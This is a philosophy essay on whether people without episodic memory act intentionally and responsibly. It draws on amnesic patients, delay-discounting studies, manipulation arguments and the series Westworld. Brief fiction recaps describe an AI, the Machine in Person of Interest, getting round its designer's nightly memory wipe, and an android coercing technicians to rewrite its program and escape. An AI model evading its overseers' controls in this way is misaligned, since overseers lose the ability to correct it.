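### Hoerl's argument that agents need episodic memory

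Many writers have thought that someone without memory would hardly be an agent. The philosopher Carl Craver quotes Samuel Johnson, who wrote in 1750 that memory places us "in the class of moral agents". Without it, Johnson argued, we would act on immediate impulse, because we could compare only objects present at the same time.

Johnson's reason does not apply to episodic memory in particular. Someone who knows that red wine gives him headaches can compare the wine in front of him with a headache he doesn't have yet, even if he can't remember any particular headache. Hoerl gives an argument that does depend on episodic memory:

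1. To understand the difference between past, present and future, a person must understand that there are things she can do only once, because what has already happened limits what she can do next.
2. A person can learn from the past without remembering particular events, but she then learns only about kinds of events, such as that fire burns.
3. Knowledge about kinds of events supports only intentions of the form "whenever this happens, do that", which she can carry out any number of times.
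4. So to understand that there are things she can do only once, she must remember particular events as having made a lasting difference.
5. So a person with no episodic memories does not understand the difference between past, present and future, and cannot intend to do something as a thing she can do only once.

Hoerl connects this understanding with responsibility, because we expect a responsible agent to consider which of her actions she won't be able to undo. He does not claim that people without episodic memory can't do anything on purpose, or that an agent must remember every event that affects her options. H.M. remembered some of his life before the operation, and Hoerl thinks this is why H.M. could understand what he had lost.

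To explain the difference, Hoerl compares patients like H.M. with the narrator of Kierkegaard's *Repetition*, who returns to Berlin to find out whether he can repeat his first visit. He takes the same lodgings and sees the same people, but the visit isn't the same because he has done it all before. The narrator remembers his first visit but fails to see that having made it changes the second. H.M. understands that doing something once can change what it means to do it again, but he doesn't remember the first time.

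The weak point in the argument is the move from the second step to the third. Facts can concern particular events as well as kinds. A man may know that his brother has died without remembering how he heard the news, and this fact can give him a reason not to phone his brother. Hoerl would probably reply that a person can know that a sentence about the past is true without understanding it, and that episodic memory enables him to understand it. We therefore need to know whether people with no episodic memories understand such sentences.

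Hoerl discusses three patients who seemed to have lost all their episodic memories. One patient, S.S., told stories about his childhood but could not add to them, as though he were repeating family folklore. Doctors described his view of his impairment as "entirely superficial". Another patient denied having any impairment, and the third insisted that he had only just regained consciousness. Hoerl takes their lack of insight to support his view that such patients have no concept of the past. But a patient can understand the past and still be wrong about his own condition. McCormack (1999), in *Temporal Concepts and Episodic Memory*, doubts both that such patients lack the concept and that lacking it would help explain their lack of insight.

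### K.C. and the future

The best evidence against Hoerl comes from Kent Cochrane, whom scientists called K.C. until his death in 2014. A motorcycle accident in 1981 destroyed nearly all of the hippocampus, which is important for memory, on both sides of his brain. He could not remember any event from his life. He kept most of the general knowledge he had acquired before the accident, and *Memory as Social Glue* (2012) reports that his working memory and his ability to reason and plan were also intact. He could play card games, for example, but he lost track of what he was doing if his attention shifted.

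The psychologist Endel Tulving asked K.C. what he would be doing the next day. K.C. was silent for fifteen seconds, then said he didn't know. He could still repeat the question, but he described his mind as "blank" when he tried to think about it. Other researchers took this as a sign that people like K.C. live in a permanent present.

*Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) argues that this does not follow, because K.C. understood time even though he could not imagine his own future. He said that people can change the future "by doing different things" but cannot change the past, and that a murderer can never undo the murder. He also placed ten of fifteen events from his life in the right order. Of the five he misplaced, he had not known about four, including three accidents in which he lost consciousness. However, he placed events too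 close to the present and thought he was about ten years younger than he was.

Craver and his colleagues consider whether K.C. was only repeating what people say about time, much as people blind from birth use visual metaphors. They reply that he also had attitudes about time. On a questionnaire, he scored in the lowest percentile for living for present pleasure, and one of his highest scores was for concern about the future.

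K.C.'s choices are better evidence, because he could not have copied them from what people say. In *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel* (2012), Kwan, Craver and colleagues asked K.C. and 18 healthy men to choose between a smaller amount of money now and a larger amount later. According to YFile, York University's news site, the larger amount was $100 or $2,000, and the delay ranged from a week to ten years.

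Most people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which psychologists call delay discounting. A common formula is

V = A / (1 + kD),

where V is the present value of a reward of size A that arrives after a delay D, and k measures impatience. If a person's k is 0.1 per month, then $100 in ten months is worth $50 to her now. Someone who cared only about the present would have a very high k and always take the money now. Someone who ignored time would have a k of zero and always wait for the larger amount. K.C. did neither. He discounted at a rate within the range of the healthy men, and he was about as consistent as they were.

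However, he could not say what he would do with the money or why he sometimes preferred to wait. Anscombe could still count his choices as intentional, since he knew which sum he was choosing and she accepts "for no particular reason" as an answer. He may have wanted more money but not wanted to wait too long for it, and on the causal theory his choice would be intentional if those desires caused it. But because he could not give this reason himself, we must infer it from his choices.

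These results count strongly against part of Hoerl's view. He holds that a person's understanding of time depends on her *continuing* to have episodic memories, and K.C. seems to have kept that understanding after losing the memories. But K.C. was about thirty when he had his accident, so he might have needed episodic memory to acquire that understanding.

A woman called H.C. is a better test of that possibility, because she has had amnesia since early childhood. She was born prematurely, and a lack of oxygen left her hippocampus about half the usual size. Craver and his colleagues report that her choices between earlier and later rewards were also indistinguishable from other people's. But she does have some episodic memory, though it is poor. To refute Hoerl completely, we would need someone who understood the past but had never remembered any of it.

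### When the choice depends on experience

K.C. could see the amounts and the delays when he chose, so he did not have to remember earlier choices. Patients do worse when they must use what happened before. Patt and colleagues (2023) gave people with hippocampal damage the usual hypothetical choices and a second task in which they actually waited for their rewards. The patients chose normally in the hypothetical task but not in the second, where they kept choosing the delayed reward even as the delays got longer. We might expect people who live in the present to take the immediate reward. One possible explanation is that the patients no longer remembered how long the last wait had been.

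In the Iowa Gambling Task, a person draws cards from several decks and has to discover which ones pay better over time. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that patients with hippocampal damage did not come to prefer the better decks, whether they had to wait six seconds between cards or could draw the next one at once. Their choices did not seem impulsive, and they showed no preference for any deck. Each draw could still be intentional, since the patients wanted to win and had to pick some card, but they could not follow a policy of drawing from the deck that had paid best.

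Imagining the future may also help people to wait. Two studies from 2015 reached different conclusions about whether it can help people with amnesia. Kwan, Craver and colleagues, in *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, found that reminders of the personal future made people with amnesia more willing to wait. But *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* describes another experiment, in which a prompt to imagine spending the reward made healthy people more willing to wait, but not people with amnesia. Both results are consistent with the finding that K.C. could choose a later reward unprompted.

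There are few patients of this kind, and their injuries differ. K.C.'s injury also damaged his thalamus and amygdala, and he rarely started a conversation afterwards. We can't tell whether his reserve came from having no memories to talk about or from the rest of the damage. A single patient is enough to show that a person can value future rewards without episodic memory, but not that losing it makes no difference to most people's choices. According to *Subjective Time in Dementia* (2021), people with Alzheimer's disease or milder impairments discount future rewards more steeply if their episodic memory is worse, though dementia affects more than memory.

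### Learning without remembering

In 1911, the psychologist Édouard Claparède described a patient with severe amnesia whose hand he had pricked with a pin hidden between his fingers. A few minutes later she had forgotten this, but when he reached for her hand again, she pulled it away. When he asked why, she said "Doesn't one have the right to withdraw her hand?" and then "Sometimes pins are hidden in people's hands."

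She clearly learned something from the pinprick, but it is less clear whether she gained a reason to withdraw her hand. She may have believed that his hand might hide a pin and pulled away to avoid it. That belief would be enough for an intentional action, even if she had no idea where she got it. Or the sight of his hand may have frightened her into pulling away, and she may have invented the pin when he pressed her for an explanation. Claparède could have helped to settle this by showing her that his hand was empty. If she had then been willing to shake it, this would suggest that she had been avoiding a pin, although an empty palm might also have calmed a fear she could not explain.

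Hoerl points out that in either case she spoke in the present tense, about what is sometimes hidden in people's hands, and never about what had happened to her. She treated other traces of the past the same way. After hearing a newspaper story, she could give some of its details when questioned, but she thought they had just happened to come into her head.

A patient known as Boswell could not even give an explanation of this kind. A brain infection had left him unable to learn to recognise new people. In an experiment by Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio, he repeatedly met one person who was kind to him, one who was unpleasant and one who was neutral. When the researchers later showed him photographs and asked whom he would go to for help, he tended to choose the kind person over the unpleasant one, although he said he did not know any of them.

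Boswell chose a face on purpose, because the researchers had asked him to choose one. The person's earlier kindness influenced his choice by making the face more appealing, but it was not his reason for choosing it. A customer who keeps returning to the café because she remembers that Ines once gave her a free cake can decide that one cake is not a good enough reason to put up with bad coffee. Boswell could not reconsider his preference in that way, because he did not know what had produced it.

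### Notes, and a diary that did not help

H.M. stayed at a research centre for two weeks in the 1960s. On three nights he rang for the nurse and asked her, with many apologies, where he was and how he came to be there. The apologies suggest he knew that being woken at night is a nuisance, though he may not have known that he had already rung on another night.

Another amnesic patient, N.A., used a written note to preserve an intention he would forget. At a routine examination he kept trying to recall a question he had wanted to ask. He eventually searched his pockets and found a note that read "Ask Dr. Squire if my memory is getting better".

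The note was a script that N.A. had written for himself, and it let him do what he had earlier intended. We could say that he was still carrying out that intention when he asked the question, since he had been trying to recover it, or that reading the note gave him a new intention with the same content. For most purposes it does not matter which we say, but it does matter that he recognised the question as his own. If he had found the note in a borrowed coat, he might have taken it for someone else's question about their own memory.

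Clive Wearing, a British musician who lost his memory after a brain infection in 1985, kept a diary for years in which he repeatedly wrote that he was now awake for the first time. He also crossed out earlier entries that made the same claim. The diary gave him the information that the patient in transient global amnesia lacks, but he refused to believe it, even though it was in his own handwriting. Hoerl, who counts him among the three patients with no episodic memories, reports that when people suggested he had lost his memory, he denied it and became anxious.

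Wearing seems to have written each entry on purpose. He wanted to record that he had woken up, and he could presumably have said so as he wrote. But he was trying to record his *first* moment of being awake, which a person can do only once, so he could not have intended any entry to repeat an earlier one. This seems to conflict with Hoerl's view, which implies that a person without episodic memories can't form intentions that depend on doing something only once. Hoerl could answer that Wearing used the words "for the first time" without fully understanding them. But Wearing crossed out the earlier entries, apparently because he saw that they could not all be true, and that is hard to explain if he did not understand the words.

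Wearing is not a typical case of amnesia, however. Craver and his colleagues contrast him with the calm and contented K.C., and suggest that Wearing's dramatic behaviour may reflect difficulty controlling his impulses. If so, we can't attribute the whole diary to his memory loss.

### Short actions and longer projects

A person who presses a bell to call a nurse needs a little working memory to keep in mind what she is doing until she has done it. She also needs to know how to press the bell and what it is for. She does not need episodic memory. K.C. could choose a sum of money and H.M. could call a nurse, though neither would remember doing so the next day.

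A project that outlasts a person's attention is more demanding, because something has to restore her aim and show her progress. When K.C. lost track of a card game, he could not recover it by remembering how it had gone. When someone asked H.M. in 1992 what he would do the next day, he replied "whatever is beneficial". That is a sensible general aim, but it does not specify any particular action for him to take the next day.

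This sort of gap matters on Bratman's theory because an agent can't coordinate her conduct around a plan she has lost. But she can keep a plan without episodic memory. N.A. kept one on paper. H.C. finished an ordinary high school, which takes years, and according to *Imagining Other People's Experiences in a Person with Impaired Episodic Memory*, her amnesia affects her memory for events more than her memory for facts. To keep working towards a diploma, a student has to know that she is enrolled and what she still has to hand in, but she doesn't have to remember the day she enrolled.

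Memory may also help people stick to what they have chosen. After someone picks one of two things she likes equally, she often comes to like the chosen one more. *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* (2017) found that this happens only if she remembers her choice. An earlier experiment reported the same change in amnesic patients who had forgotten what they chose, but according to the 2017 study, that result was a statistical artefact. If that is right, a person who forgets choosing the mountains over the sea may be just as undecided when she next thinks about her holiday. A booking confirmation would show her what she had chosen, but might not make her like it more.

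Episodic memory does more than preserve facts that a note could hold. Boyle argues in *Learning From the Past* that it lets people learn from an event after it is over. Suppose Ines discovers on Friday that the café's scales have been wrong all week. If she remembers a customer wincing at his coffee on Tuesday, she can now work out why. If she had only a note from Tuesday saying that the customer was difficult, she would be left with the wrong lesson and without the detail that could correct it.

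Memory also matters when others ask Ines to account for what she did. Mahr and Csibra (2018) propose that people construct episodic memories partly to justify their claims about the past to others. Ines can tell the customer what she remembers doing on Tuesday, and he can question her about it. K.C. could only have told the customer what someone else had reported or what K.C. had worked out. That would limit what K.C. could say in his own defence, but it would not make his original action less intentional.

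Someone can intend to repeat an action even without an episodic memory of having done it. Suppose a nurse tells a patient in transient global amnesia that he asked her the same question a minute ago. He doesn't remember asking, and in a few minutes he will have forgotten this exchange too, but he believes her. If he then says "I'm sorry, I'll have to ask you again", he is repeating the question on purpose.

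## Choice: repeated behaviour and scripts written by someone else

A patient who learns that he asked the same question a minute ago can choose whether to ask it again. A person chooses something when she settles on it over an alternative she believes is open to her, and she can't choose to repeat an action that she believes she is doing for the first time.

Real patients are often confused or ill in other ways, so an invented case is easier to assess. Suppose that Vera is well except that she forgets each day overnight. Every morning she remembers everything up to Sunday evening, when her neighbour left for a fortnight and asked her to water his cactus once while he was away. She thinks it is Monday. She sees that the cactus's soil is dry on top and considers waiting until the weekend, but decides to water it now because she might otherwise forget. She makes the same decision for the same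 reason on each of the next thirteen mornings, and the cactus has rotted by the time her neighbour comes home.

Vera watered the cactus on purpose fourteen times, and each time she chose to. She never chose to water it *again*.

### If the reasons had been different

Someone who watched all fourteen mornings couldn't tell whether Vera was choosing to reach for the jug or would have reached for it whatever happened, because nothing that mattered to her decision changed from one morning to the next.

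The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza have an influential account of what he would need to know. They hold that a person has the control that moral responsibility requires only if the process behind her action is reasons-responsive, meaning that it would have produced different behaviour given sufficient reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with Frank Zappa playing the banjo in his studio. If Jimi Hendrix had walked in and asked him to play the guitar, Zappa would gladly have put the banjo down. In a second version, a demon, Jerry Garcia, wants to hear the banjo and will take over Zappa's mind if he shows any sign of stopping. Garcia never has to intervene. Zappa can't avoid playing the banjo, but he plays it as freely as before, because the process that actually leads him to play would have responded to Hendrix if Garcia had kept out of it.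 Fischer calls this guidance control, and it doesn't require that Zappa could have done something else.

The process need not respond to every good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* supplement describes a woman, Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz too much to stop for $100, but who needs money and would stop for $1,000. She might keep dancing even if she heard that her mother was injured, while admitting that she ought to go and help. Fischer and Ravizza would say that she is receptive to this reason, because she recognises it, but does not react to it. They still count her as responsive enough, provided that her responses form a sane pattern. Stopping for $1,000 but not for $1,001 would not be a sane pattern.

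To find out whether Vera's decision responds to reasons, we would have to change the reasons. The neighbour could phone to say that his sister has already watered the cactus, or someone could soak the soil until it looked wet. If Vera would then leave the cactus alone, her decision does respond to reasons, and deciding the same way when the reasons are the same doesn't count against that. She has the same evidence every morning, the same wish to help and the same worry about forgetting, so it would be stranger if she had watered the cactus on nine mornings and left it dry on five, and we would want to know what had made the difference.

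The account is harder to apply to compulsions, because Fischer and Ravizza give no general rule for telling one process from another. They discuss Brown, who is addicted to a drug and would resist it only if a very strong reason gave him more energy or focus than usual. In their view, he would then be acting from a different process. Critics ask why it couldn't be the same process, one that responds only to strong reasons. A man who checks his stove ten times would presumably stop if the curtains caught fire, but this hardly shows that he could stop because his wife is waiting in the car. Ishtiyaque Haji proposes that we identify the process by the desire that moves the agent and by whatever gives that desire its strength. The man's desire to check would then yield to very few reasons. This dispute doesn't affect Vera's case, because an ordinary phone call would change her mind.

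### Replaying one decision a thousand times

Peter van Inwagen imagined a more exact repetition than Vera's. *Thomist Libertarianism is Committed to Mysterianism* (Babakhanian, 2024) quotes the passage. Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and she freely tells the truth. Van Inwagen assumes for the sake of argument that a free act must be undetermined, so the past and the laws of nature leave open what she will do. God then returns the universe to its state one minute before her choice and lets it run forward again, a thousand times.

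Since Alice's choice is undetermined, she will presumably lie in some replays and tell the truth in others. Suppose the proportions settle at about half and half. Anyone watching will come to think that what she does in the next replay is a matter of chance. But the original choice was just like the replays, so it seems to have been a matter of chance too, and then it is hard to see how it was up to her.

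Libertarians, who believe that people have free will and that it requires undetermined acts, sometimes reply that Alice herself, rather than any event inside her, causes her choice. Van Inwagen answers that she will then cause herself to tell the truth in some replays and to lie in others, and which she does will still look like a matter of chance. Even so, he thinks that free will undeniably exists and that how it can exist is a mystery.

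Laura Ekstrom objected that Peter van Inwagen uses "chance" in two senses. An act may be a matter of chance because its probability was less than one, or because it happened without any purpose, and only the lack of purpose clearly rules out freedom. In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo therefore restates the problem without the word "chance". In his example, Clara is deciding whether to turn a key that will light either a red or a white lamp at random. Nobody thinks it is up to her which lamp lights. Unknown to her, scientists have put a device in her head that works half the time. When it works, it scrambles her deliberation and makes her equally likely to turn the key or leave it. When it fails, her own deliberation happens to make the two options equally likely. Shabo asks what makes the decision up to her when the device fails, since nothing about her beforehand differs between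 the times she turns the key and the times she doesn't.

Clara's deliberation differs from the device in one way, though it may not be the way libertarians need. If the bet had been more attractive, deliberating would presumably have made her more likely to turn the key, whereas the device would still have kept the odds even. Replaying her decision can't reveal this difference, because the bet is the same in every replay.

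The replays also might not give van Inwagen's result. Pruss (2022) lists three possibilities: the proportion of one choice could settle somewhere between none and all, Alice could make the same choice every time, or the proportion could keep changing. Buchak argues in *Free Acts and Chance* that van Inwagen's claim about the chances is unjustified, although other philosophers had taken it for granted.

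Pruss counts a run of identical choices against the agent's control as well. This makes sense if freedom requires that the past leave a choice open, since a thousand identical results suggest that it did not. But we would also expect identical results from someone with a decisive reason. If Alice knew that her lie would send an innocent man to prison, and she cared about him, it would be alarming if she lied in even one replay out of ten. Whether her choices vary or repeat under identical conditions therefore does not show whether she was in control.

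God's replays also differ from Vera's mornings in that their effects don't accumulate. Every time God rolls back the universe, he undoes whatever Alice said, so she never has a series of lies to answer for. Vera's forgetting doesn't undo what she did, so by the end of the fortnight the cactus has had fourteen jugs of water.

### Deciding once to do the same thing every day

Tomas is tired of studying the menu at work, so in January he decides to have lentil soup every day. By March he orders it without thinking. He has chosen the whole series of lunches, but he may not choose anything on a particular Thursday. Vera chooses her lunch anew every morning and never chooses the series.

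Tomas has what Bratman calls a policy. In later work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Bratman gives some policies a larger role. A commitment to work hard after dinner, for example, takes priority over other plans that come up in the evening. Bratman thinks that a person's self-governing policies can speak for her, partly because they tie her activities together over time in the same way that her identity does. Lentil soup is too trivial for this, but someone who has refused a drink every evening for nine years may have shown more of who she is by repeating herself than she would have by varying. (Owens's swimmer, who keeps his trunks on because he always does, never decided on the series.)

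Vera could also follow a policy if she adopted it early enough. Suppose she decided years ago to walk to the shops instead of driving. She still remembers this decision every morning and acts on it, although she doesn't know how often she has done so since Sunday. If she adopts a policy on Wednesday, she will forget it by Thursday unless she writes it down. So to choose a series of actions, she must remember the policy or have a written record of it, but she need not remember following it.

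Other people can also preserve what an agent would otherwise forget. Favard's *The maze wasn't made for you* describes the Machine, a surveillance system in the television series *Person of Interest*, whose designer makes it delete its identity and most of its memories every midnight. Under a false name, the Machine acquires a company and hires people to copy its code onto paper and type it back in the next day. Because the staff remember what to do, the Machine can keep up a practice that it would otherwise lose every night.

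### Responsibility for the series

If Vera knew that she had watered the cactus yesterday, she would have a good reason not to water it today, and she would act on that reason. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, she would react to this reason but is not receptive to it. Her decisions respond to almost everything except what she did on earlier mornings. She is therefore answerable for each watering, which was a harmless favour in itself, but not for the fourteen waterings together, which killed the plant.

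Her position changes if a doctor explained her condition to her before that Sunday. She can work out every morning that it may not be Monday, and she could look at a newspaper or tie a ribbon to the pot when she has watered it. If she doesn't bother, we can blame her for that, and it seems fair to blame her for the cactus too. But she still hasn't repeated herself on purpose. She is like the man who told his dinner guest the same story twice, except that she had more warning.

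The repeated acts can also be wrong. Suppose that the neighbour left a bowl of coins beside the cactus, and that every morning Vera takes one, telling herself that it is just this once. She has stolen fourteen coins and is answerable for all of them. But she is not a persistent thief like someone who takes the fourteenth coin while remembering the other thirteen, and so cannot sincerely tell himself that it is just this once. People often blame a repeat offender more because he had time to think about what he had done and still went on, but Vera never had that time.

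On Fischer and Ravizza's account, Vera can be responsible for something she sincerely denies having done. They require a person to have taken responsibility for the way she makes decisions. She must have come to see that what she does makes a difference to the world, and accepted that other people may fairly hold her to moral expectations. Andrew Eshleman objects that people often deserve blame precisely because they fail to see themselves as the source of a harm. If the requirement were that Vera recognise every past act as her own, she would no longer be responsible for a day's acts by the next morning. But she only needs to have taken responsibility for how she makes decisions, which she did while she was growing up and has not forgotten. It is less clear that someone who had forgotten every day since infancy could have done so.

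### An actor's lines

Vera's reasons are at least her own. Other agents repeat themselves because someone else has decided what they will do.

An actor playing Macbeth says "Is this a dagger which I see before me" eight times a week. He intentionally speaks the line, plays Macbeth and frightens the front row, but he isn't asking anyone about a dagger. He chose to say the words Shakespeare wrote. Like Ines with the card in the café, he follows the script for reasons that are not in it, such as his wages and his love of the part. If a spectator collapsed, he would stop in the middle of the line and call for a doctor, even though that isn't in the script.

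Someone might install the script in him with a device. If the device simply moved his jaw and tongue, he would not be speaking on purpose, just as the patient whose therapist lifts her arm is not exercising. But a subtler device might make him believe that a dagger is hanging in the air and want to know whether it is real. He would then sincerely ask his question in Shakespeare's words, without suspecting that anyone had written them. He would pass Davidson's test because his belief and desire would cause him to ask, and Anscombe's because he could say what he was asking and why.

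The man with the device has nevertheless lost a choice that the actor still has. The actor knows there is a script and can decide to stop following it, for instance by resigning. The man can't make that decision because he doesn't know he is following a script.

### Pereboom's four cases

Philosophers use cases like this to argue about freedom. Derk Pereboom's four-case argument is the best known. He directs it at compatibilists, who believe that people can act freely and responsibly even if the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens (determinism). In each case, Professor Plum commits a murder and satisfies the conditions that compatibilists have proposed for responsibility. He may, for instance, want to have the desire he acts on and be responsive to reasons.

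1. Neuroscientists stimulate Plum's brain from moment to moment and so cause all his decisions, including his decision to kill. Plum is not responsible for the murder.
2. The neuroscientists instead program Plum early in his life, so that years later he will reason his way to the same decision. The delay makes no relevant difference, so he is not responsible.
3. Plum's upbringing replaces the programming. Other people indoctrinate him so strictly as a child that he later decides to kill. This too makes no relevant difference, so he is not responsible.
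4. Plum grows up normally in a world where determinism is true. Nobody manipulates him, but causes beyond his control fix his decision, just as they did in the other cases. So he is not responsible here either.

Pereboom argues that determinism is the best explanation of the first three verdicts. If he is right, nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything, at least in the sense of deserving blame simply for having done wrong.

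A compatibilist can reject the first verdict. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the manipulation argument*, takes this "hard line", although he grants the appeal of judging that a radically manipulated agent is neither free nor responsible. The argument can then start from the normal Plum. If he is responsible and no neighbouring cases differ in a relevant way, the manipulated Plum is responsible too. Frankfurt similarly accepts that a manipulator might give a person a whole new character and leave him responsible for what he does with it, and points out that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us.

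Other compatibilists look for a relevant difference in the agent's history. In an example by Alfred Mele, someone secretly brainwashes Beth overnight and turns her into a psychological near-duplicate of Ann. The next day both women do the same thing for the same reasons, but Beth does not seem to act as freely as Ann. According to Mele, this is because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's ability to assess her new values, whereas Ann had the chance to accept or reject hers.

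This is a good account of Beth, but it doesn't protect compatibilists from every kind of manipulation. Mele himself imagines a goddess, Diana, who creates a zygote in a deterministic world so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will do what she wants thirty years later. Nobody interferes with Ernie after that, and he can question his values as he grows up, like anyone else. Mele suggests that compatibilists have to accept that Ernie is responsible. The hard line is easier to believe here than in Pereboom's first case, because Ernie works out for himself what to do, even though Diana knew what he would conclude.

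Pereboom's argument depends on Plum's killing on purpose, because compatibilists would already excuse him if his arm had jerked and knocked his victim off a balcony. So even if Pereboom is right that a manipulated person is not responsible, it does not follow that the person is not acting intentionally. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) challenges the assumption that Plum acts intentionally in the first case. Its conclusion is plausible if the neuroscientists would cause his next decision regardless of what he had just concluded, since they, rather than his own reasons, would then be guiding his behaviour. This objection does not extend to the second case, where Plum's own reasoning leads him to the murder once the programming is complete.

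### Loops in Westworld

The television series *Westworld*, which began in 2016, combines memory loss with manipulation. It is set in a park where human guests pay to live out a western among androids called hosts. Writers give each host a character, a past and a repeating storyline, and the staff wipe the hosts' memories so that they can begin again. Dolores, a rancher's daughter, repeats the same loop for years, and it often ends in her rape.

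If hosts have beliefs and desires at all, Dolores does many things on purpose within a single loop. She knows where she is going and why when she sets off for town, and she can respond to what a guest says to her. But like Vera, she does not know that she is repeating herself, and like Plum in the second case, she has motives that someone gave her. The writers chose the loop, and erasing her memory prevents her from rejecting it, because she can't refuse to go through something again if she thinks it is new. Favard recounts that this changes when an update to the hosts' program, called Reveries, gives them access to their old memories, and Dolores begins to recall what guests have done to her.

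Robert Ford, one of the hosts' two creators, thinks humans are no better off. In a speech that South quotes in *Westworld and Philosophy*, he claims that people live "in loops as tight and as closed as the hosts do" and seldom question their choices. People may seldom question their choices, but Tomas, who never questions his lentil soup, would stop ordering it if his doctor told him to eat less salt. In the second season, a computer system says that simple algorithms guide human behaviour. That would make people easy to predict, but we can also predict what people will do by knowing their reasons. Anyone who knew Matilda well could predict that she would stop dancing for $1,000.

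### Maeve's escape

Maeve, a host who runs the park's brothel, starts to remember an earlier role in which she was a farmer and saw her daughter die. She finds that she can wake up in the workshop where technicians repair damaged hosts. She forces two of them, Felix and Sylvester, to alter her program, and with their help she plans to leave the park by train. At the end of the first season Bernard, a host who works for the park, shows her on a tablet that someone had written the whole rebellion into her code, with steps including "recruit", "coerce" and "mainland infiltration". She refuses to believe him. On the train she sees a mother and daughter, and gets off to look for her own daughter.

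Maeve's escape up to that point seems intentional. She threatens Felix to make him change her program so that she can get out. Someone else gave her this aim, but it is still her aim, just as the man with the subtler device really wants to know about the dagger.

Whether she also chose how to escape depends on how much the storyline fixed. "Recruit" and "coerce" seem to name only general steps. If she would have bribed Felix had she been unable to frighten him, she was working out the means for herself. An earlier scene suggests much tighter control. Felix shows her a screen on which her dialogue branches out as she speaks, and she freezes when she sees it. If the park's writers composed every branch, she resembles Block's conversation machine. But the screen might only be displaying words that her own thinking is about to produce. It would then be like the detective's list in Anscombe's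 example, which records what someone does, except that the screen runs slightly ahead of her. The series does not make clear which of these is true.

Maeve departs from the script on the tablet when she gets off the train to return to the park. Favard describes this return as the first time she acts out of free will, and reports that the series' creators, Lisa Joy and Jonathan Nolan, stressed this in interviews. Departing from the script isn't enough to make the return free, since a fault in her code or a device like the one in Clara's head might also have made her get off. The case for freedom is stronger because she gets off for a reason, but that reason is her love for a daughter whom the park's writers invented for her. If her escape was unfree because someone else had supplied her motive, her return is no freer.

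The creators could give a better reason for their verdict. By the time Maeve gets off the train, Bernard has told her about the storyline. She may not believe him, but for the first time she can think of following it or dropping it as options. She is closer to the actor, who knows he is following a script, than to the man who really wonders whether he sees a dagger.

Maeve's changes to her own character are harder to assess. Philosophy Talk's *The Philosophy of Westworld* points out that she changes herself by having the technicians move the sliders that set her traits, not by asking for a new past. The change is as sudden as Beth's, but Beth's brainwashers bypassed her judgement, while Maeve decides for herself what to be like. However, the storyline may have included that decision. If it did, whoever wrote it changed Maeve through her own judgement, which is closer to what Diana does with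 Ernie than to what the brainwashers do to Beth.

### Arnold's theory of consciousness

Arnold, Ford's late partner, theorised that the hosts could become conscious through an inner journey that starts with memory, continues with improvisation and then self-interest, and ends at something no one can program. Favard compares this with David Chalmers's "hard problem" of explaining why there is something it is like to be a conscious system. Ford answers that there is nothing to explain, because consciousness does not exist.

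Neither of them offers a theory of intentional action. A person lying awake with toothache has plenty of experience and may be doing nothing on purpose, so explaining how hosts come to feel pain would not by itself explain when they act intentionally. If O'Brien is right to suggest that intentional agents must have experiences, Arnold's journey might produce something that acting on purpose requires, but it would not follow that an agent must take each of his steps to act on purpose. Vera waters the cactus on purpose without remembering the past week, and the actor speaks Macbeth's lines on purpose without changing a word. Maeve is safely on the train when she decides to go back for her daughter, though self-interest would have kept her there.

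## Attribution: how variation and repetition affect judgements of intention

Maeve looks free when she gets off the train, whatever made her do it. People often see intention in behaviour before they know anything about what produces it. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of triangles and a circle moving around, and the viewers described pursuit, fear and escape, although the shapes had no intentions. The features that make behaviour look intentional can therefore differ from those that make it intentional, and psychologists can study the appearance by changing one feature of the behaviour at a time.

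### Infants watching boxes and circles

Infants can't say whether they think a shape is trying to do something, so experimenters measure how long infants look at it. They repeat an event until the infant loses interest, then change it. If the infant looks longer at one change than at another, the infant probably found that change more surprising.

*The role of behavioural cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy* (Biro, Csibra and Gergely, 2007) reviews many experiments of this kind. In one design, a small circle repeatedly jumps over a block to reach a large circle, and then the experimenters remove the block. An infant who thinks the small circle is trying to reach the large one should expect it to go straight there, and be surprised if it still jumps. Nine- and twelve-month-olds responded this way. When the block had never been in the way, so the jumps were pointless from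 the start, infants showed no particular expectation.

In 2005 Kamewari and colleagues tried this design on infants aged six and a half months, using real objects and people. The infants attributed a goal to a person and to a humanoid robot, but not to a moving box. The box didn't look human, and it had also taken the same route every time, so either difference could explain the result. In *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants*, Csibra (2008) used a box that varied its route slightly, sometimes passing the obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. Infants of the same age attributed a goal to it. Csibra concluded that variability is the most important behavioural cue for identifying a goal-directed agent.

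Biro and Leslie (2007) found something similar with a different method. They showed infants a wooden rod approaching one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions to see whether the infants expected the rod to approach the same toy or the same place. Older infants attributed a goal if the rod started moving by itself and had a noticeable effect on the toy. The youngest, at about six months, did so only if the rod also reached the toy in varied ways.

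Variation probably helps because it shows which part of the behaviour stays the same. A box that always takes one path could be running on a rail. If it takes two paths to the same place, its goal is more likely to be reaching that place than following either path.

Variation alone isn't enough for infants to see a goal in behaviour. In a 1999 experiment, infants saw an object fly over blocks of different heights, always just clearing them. In the control condition, the block hung in the air, so the object could have taken a straight path to its target. The object's flight still varied with the height of the block, but these infants formed no expectation about what it would do next. Biro and colleagues infer that infants see a goal when the behaviour is the most efficient way to reach it in the circumstances.

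Unpredictable movement suggests that something is an agent, while efficient adjustment to circumstances suggests that it has a goal. These cues can point to different objects. In an animation by Rochat and colleagues, one disc changes speed and direction unpredictably while another follows it at a constant speed. The first disc moves more like an independent agent, but the second adjusts its path to reach the first.

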